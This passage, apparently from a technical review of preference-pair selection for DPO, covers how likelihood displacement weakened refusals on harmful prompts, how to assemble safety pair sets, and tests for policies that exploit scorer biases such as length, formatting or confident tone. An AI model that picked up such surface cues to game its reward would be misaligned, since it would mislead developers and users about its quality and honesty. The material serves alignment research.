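The score is zero when the two sums are identical and negative when they have little in common. A higher score predicts more displacement. Computing it takes one pass of the data through the model, with no training. On UltraFeedback, chosen responses lost more probability in groups of 512 pairs with higher CHES scores, and the order of the groups matched the prediction exactly. Edit distance did not predict the loss, so a small edit distance is not a reliable sign that a minimally edited pair will cause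 displacement. The raw score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer, so the researchers filtered with a length-normalized version.

The main experiment shows that displacement can weaken safety training. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two responses to harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench. A judge model labeled refusals as better than answers, and a reward model broke ties. The models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop.

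Refusal rates did not drop when training kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, most of which paired a refusal with an answer. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals declined again when more pairs were kept. Adding a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen response also prevented the drop, though refusal rates rose less than with filtering. Razin and colleagues offer no universal cutoff, so a developer has to rank the pairs within a dataset and try several cutoffs.

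Best-versus-worst selection gives some protection here. If a policy refuses a request 90% of the time, two random responses are both refusals 81% of the time, but all five responses in a pool are refusals only 59% of the time. In the remaining pools, a refusal can be paired with an answer. On requests the policy almost always refuses, a larger pool helps little, and the pair will be the highest- and lowest-scoring refusals. A minimum score gap may not remove these pairs. The safety threshold for LLM-jp-4 was one point out of five, and two refusals of different quality could easily differ by that much.

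The results of Razin and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues show that the two responses in a pair can be too similar or too different. A model can learn to stop refusing when both responses are nearly identical refusals, and it can learn a surface cue when it is easy to tell who wrote each response. Pairing a refusal with a harmful answer from the same policy avoids both problems, but it doesn't teach the model where the boundary of harm lies.

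### What to put in a safety pair set

No study has tested a complete mixture, so the proportions have to come from trials on the model being trained. The evidence supports including the following.

1. **Refusals over harmful answers.** Sample both responses from the policy, and have a scorer confirm that the rejected one is actually unsafe. Include harmful requests in mild language, like the one about an ex-partner's email.

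2. **Answers over refusals, for harmless twins.** Build these prompts from the harmful ones so that they share their wording. Among prompts containing a given alarming word, such as "kill", a refusal should be the chosen response about half of the time. $\text{Acc}_f$ for refusal is then close to 0.5 for that word, and the policy has to use the rest of the prompt. People should check a sample of the harmless labels.

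3. **Refusals that name the request and begin in different ways.** The policy can write them itself if a system prompt asks it to. Count the first five words of the chosen refusals, and rewrite some if one opening dominates.

4. **Careful answers over careless ones.** These suit what Neuwinger and colleagues call bounded prompts, where a useful answer should still withhold some details.

5. **A smaller number of good refusals over poor ones.** Rank them by length-normalized CHES and drop those with the highest scores. Explained refusals are longer than bare ones, so match their lengths where possible. During training, watch the log-probability of the chosen responses as well as the margin, because a falling value is the first sign of displacement.

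6. **Refusals that begin late.** Xue and colleagues describe a fine-tuning method that puts a few words of agreement before the refusal, so that the model learns to stop after a bad start. A preference pair can do the same by giving both responses that opening and having only the chosen one turn back.

The developer should also check the helpfulness pairs in the same training run. If a refusal lost to an answer on a harmful prompt, the developer should rescore that prompt's responses for safety or remove the pair. As described earlier, Movva and colleagues greatly improved a reward model's accuracy on safety by relabeling 1,000 such pairs, which suggests that a modest number of them can matter.

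## Testing what the trained model learned

Finding out what a policy learned requires testing it after training, because an audit of the pairs shows only what it could learn from them. Training metrics are little help, because they improve no matter which feature the policy uses.

### Why loss and pair accuracy mislead

The training loss falls whenever the implicit margins grow, and pair accuracy on held-out data rises whenever the policy agrees with the scorer more often. The earlier scorer's ratings correlate 0.6 with quality and 0.4 with length. If quality and length are unrelated, a policy that had learned only length would correctly order 76% of that scorer's held-out best-versus-worst pairs from pools of five, and one that had learned only quality would order 87%. One that had learned both, in the scorer's proportions, would reach about 93%. The policy that has learned the scorer's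 bias toward length does best because the labels contain the same bias.

This also happens in real runs. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the model with the lowest training loss did not have the best win rate. The policies that Curci and colleagues trained on single-pair data ordered their pairs far more accurately but improved little on benchmarks.

### Judges that share the scorer's tastes

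Developers therefore usually have a judge model compare the trained policy's answers with another model's. This is a better test only if the judge's errors differ from the scorer's.

Suppose a scorer and a judge both give one point for each unit of quality and half a point for each heading. Training that adds two headings to every answer and no quality raises the judge's score by one point, as does training that adds one unit of quality. The rise therefore can't show which of the two the policy learned. The two explanations make different predictions only when higher quality and more headings don't occur together. Given a good answer without headings and a slightly worse one with three, a policy that learned quality favors the first, while a policy that learned headings favors the second.

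This matters for alignment because developers use preference pairs to teach behavior they can't fully specify, such as honesty. If the scorer and the judge both reward a confident tone, an honest model and a merely confident one get similar marks on questions both can answer. The two models behave differently on questions neither can answer, but a test set with few such questions will not reveal the difference, and users may be the first to find it.

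In an extreme case, Oh and colleagues used DeBERTa, a weak reward model, as the judge. Some policies won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting model, while their average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o to make the training pairs, supply the answers that the trained model had to beat, and judge the results. In measurements they cite from other settings, judges favored models trained on their own data by about 24% on average, and by 3% to 9% when the judge and the data generator only shared a model family. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the candidates instead, the trained model improved by 8.4 points rather than 13.6. The 5.2-point difference could reflect GPT-4o's favoritism or its better ratings, and the experiment can't separate the two.

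Changing the judge helps only with errors that the new judge doesn't share. All five scorers Zhang and colleagues tested favored bold text, so replacing one with another would not have removed that bias.

A larger fixed test set doesn't solve the problem either. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction of a reward model from one that overcorrects or moves the bias to another feature, even if the true quality of every response is known. In the proof, the same reward model, correction and test set can lead to any of these outcomes, depending only on the starting policy. The trained policy writes responses that the test set doesn't contain, so the developer has to measure those responses.

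### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval does use the policy's own responses. Its original win rate rewarded long answers, and Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced a correction. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model beats baseline}) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

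Here $\theta$ is the model's overall advantage, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so the first few hundred extra characters count for more than the next few hundred. The last term adjusts for each instruction's difficulty, $\gamma_x$, which Dubois and colleagues estimated once from all the models on the leaderboard. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero.

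Suppose a model's answer is 500 characters longer than the baseline's on 80% of instructions and 500 characters shorter on the rest. The standard deviation of the difference is then 400, so the length feature is tanh(500/400) = 0.85 for the longer answers and −0.85 for the shorter ones. The judge prefers the model's answer 61% of the time when it is longer and 22% when it is shorter, so the ordinary win rate is 53%.

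If we ignore the instruction term, these two rates correspond to log-odds of 0.45 and −1.25. Their midpoint, −0.40, estimates $\theta$, and $\phi$ is 1.0. Removing the length term gives a win rate of $\sigma(-0.40)$, or 40%. The model seemed slightly better than the baseline only because most of its answers were longer.

The length correction works well against simple attempts to raise the win rate by writing more. When GPT-4 Turbo was asked for detailed answers instead of concise ones, its ordinary win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. It lowered the win rate of a DPO-trained Mistral model, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, from 34.9% to 30.0%, and the model dropped eight places.

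But the 40% estimate depends on the regression's assumption that extra length helps as much as missing length hurts, because none of the model's answers in the example had the same length as the baseline's. This assumption can be much less safe in real runs. Over three rounds of training by Tsai and colleagues, a Mistral model's answers grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters while its length-controlled win rate rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. The team had not checked whether the regression holds for answers that long. Hu and colleagues instead compared answers of similar length, which requires reference answers in several length ranges.

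The standard error that AlpacaEval reports for the length-controlled win rate can also mislead. It was at most 0.26 points in Tsai and colleagues' runs, but it reflects the fit of the regression, not the much larger sampling error mentioned earlier.

The regression's main limitation is that it controls only for length. A judge's bias toward lists or its own phrasing stays in $\theta$ and counts as quality. Dubois and colleagues point out that a developer can add other features to the regression in the same way, such as a count of headings or bold phrases.

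A correction for length can strengthen another bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a reinforcement-learning experiment in which a per-token penalty shortened a Llama model's answers from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of free-form factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Runs without the penalty showed neither change. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the penalty a success. The experiment did not use DPO, but a length correction in DPO could also shift a policy toward other features.

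### Changing only the surface feature

A more direct test is to edit held-out responses so that only the surface feature changes, and see whether the policy's implicit reward changes too. Moya and colleagues use such pairs to measure reliance on surface features. Let $m_i$ be the implicit margin between a response and its edited copy. The measure is the average squared margin over $n$ such pairs:

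$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i^2$$

If training has left the policy indifferent to the feature, every margin is zero and so is $E$.

In this example, three responses each have a version with headings and a version without, and β is 0.1. For the first response, the version with headings has a log-probability of −210 under the trained policy and −230 under the reference policy, so its log-ratio is 20 and its implicit reward is 2.0. The version without headings has a log-ratio of 10 and an implicit reward of 1.0, so the margin is 1.0.

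| Response | Log-ratio with headings | Log-ratio without headings | Implicit margin | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 14 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The average of the last column is 0.56. The plain average of the margins is only 0.13, which would look like near-indifference to headings, although they matter a good deal for two of the three responses. Squaring keeps opposite preferences from canceling but hides their direction, so the signed margins are also worth reporting for each kind of prompt.

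A value of 0.56 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Its square root, 0.75, is the typical size of the margin that headings alone produce. If the typical margin on ordinary held-out pairs is 1.5, adding or removing headings changes the implicit reward by half as much as the typical difference between a chosen and a rejected response. This ratio also makes runs easier to compare, because a policy that has moved further from the reference policy tends to have larger margins on all pairs.

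Almost any edit changes a response's probability a little, so the test needs a second comparison. Replacing a few words with synonyms, in an edit of about the same size, shows how large the margins are when neither the feature nor the meaning changes.

The edits must also leave quality unchanged. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for reducing shortcuts in reward models, automatically discards an edit if it is empty or identical to the original, or if the two versions share less than 55% of their tokens (75% for code). Edits to math and code must keep every number. When editing for length, the method removes only redundant text, and only from chosen responses that are substantially longer than the rejected ones. A shortened answer can pass all these checks and still have lost a useful warning, so someone should also read a sample of the edits.

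$E$ measures only what training changed. If the reference policy already used headings in every answer and DPO didn't change that, $E$ would be zero even though every answer would still have headings.

### When the surface feature points the wrong way

The third test measures whether the trained model favors quality or the surface feature when the two conflict. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built for this. GPT-4o wrote most of the correct and incorrect responses, and an uncensored model wrote the harmful ones. Each response has a concise version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with markdown formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct response has the more elaborate style in three of them, the same style in three, and the less elaborate style in three.

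The benchmark can also test DPO-trained chat models, because their implicit rewards can rank the responses. Two such models had almost the same accuracy when the styles matched.

| Model | Correct response more elaborate | Same style | Incorrect response more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 DPO 13B | 86.9% | 66.7% | 37.7% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Tülu model's accuracy fell below chance when style favored the wrong answer. If the errors in its ranking are roughly normal, the three figures imply that the difference in style moved its implicit reward about 1.7 times as much as the difference in correctness did. SOLAR slightly favored plainer answers. A developer who tested only responses in the same style would have thought the two models equivalent. The models had different starting points and training data, so the comparison doesn't show whether pair selection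 caused them to treat style differently.

Style may matter most where correctness is hard to judge. When style favored the wrong answer, the Skywork reward model chose the right one in 46.6% of comparisons overall, but in only 28.4% of those about math and 30.7% of those about code. A developer who uses such a model as the scorer should include math and code in this test.

Moya and colleagues applied the same idea to artificial data in the hotel and emoji tasks described earlier, which reverse a correlation that held in training. For real pairs, a developer can take the most predictive features from the audit and write a few hundred pairs in which those features favor the worse response. If the chosen responses in training were usually longer, for instance, the test should pair short correct answers with long wrong ones.

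### Changing only how the pairs are picked

These three tests show whether a policy relies on a surface feature, but not whether the extreme pairs caused this, because a policy can learn the same feature from any pairs labeled by a biased scorer. Separating the two causes requires a second training run that differs only in how the pairs are chosen.

1. Sample and score all the responses before training, and use the same pools for both runs.

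2. From each pool, build one best-versus-worst pair and one best-versus-random pair. The chosen response is then the same in both. This matters because Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses affects DPO results most. If a filter removes either pair, drop the prompt from both runs.

3. Train both policies from the same checkpoint with the same β, learning rate, batch size and number of steps. Repeat with at least three random seeds. In Oh and colleagues' least stable setting with a safety reward model, the change in benchmark accuracy had a standard deviation of 15.9 points across seeds.

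4. Save checkpoints along the way. Compare the policies at the same step, and again where they have gained equally on an intended feature, such as the share of correct answers.

5. Have both policies answer new prompts, and count every feature from the audit. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and repeating the test with a second starting model.

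The fourth step prevents the common mistake of attributing extra length to the extreme pairs when the policy has only moved further. Suppose the best-versus-worst run makes answers 150 characters longer and raises accuracy by 3 points, while the best-versus-random run adds 93 characters and 1.9 points. The first policy is wordier, but both gained about 50 characters per point of accuracy, as the joint-normal case predicts, so the first policy only moved further. If the second run had added just 40 characters for its 1.9 points, the extreme pairs would be the likely cause of the extra length.

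Existing studies come close to this design but don't match it. Oh and colleagues fixed the prompt pool, the starting model and the training budget, but their active rule chose prompts as well as pairs, and each policy generated its own responses during training. Huang and Goyal came closer by picking different pairs from the same pools of five responses, but their rule could change the chosen response too. In their runs on pairs from two fixed models, the trained policy's answers reflected the difference in emoji use between chosen and rejected responses, which is a good reason to count features in new answers.

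The table shows how to read the results when both runs have gained equally on the intended feature.

| Measurement | Suggests the extreme pairs taught the feature | Suggests the scorer taught it |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Best-versus-worst leads on the ordinary rate, but not on the length-controlled rate | Both runs lose a similar share of their gain when length is controlled |
| Squared margin on edited responses, relative to ordinary pairs | Clearly larger after best-versus-worst training | Similar in both runs, and well above the margin for synonym edits |
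| Accuracy when the feature favors the wrong answer | Lower after best-versus-worst training, though the runs match when styles match | Similarly low in both runs |
| Feature counts in new answers | Higher after best-versus-worst training | Similarly raised in both runs |

The first row applies only to length. If the squared margins are no larger than those for synonym edits, the wrong-way accuracy is close to the same-style accuracy, and the feature counts haven't changed, the policy probably didn't learn the feature under either rule.

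The measurements can also disagree. A policy may have large margins in favor of emojis and still write almost none, because emojis were so rare under the reference policy that even a large relative increase leaves them rare. Users won't notice the preference at first, but emojis may start to appear if the developer later uses the policy's implicit reward to rank responses or trains it for another round on similar pairs.
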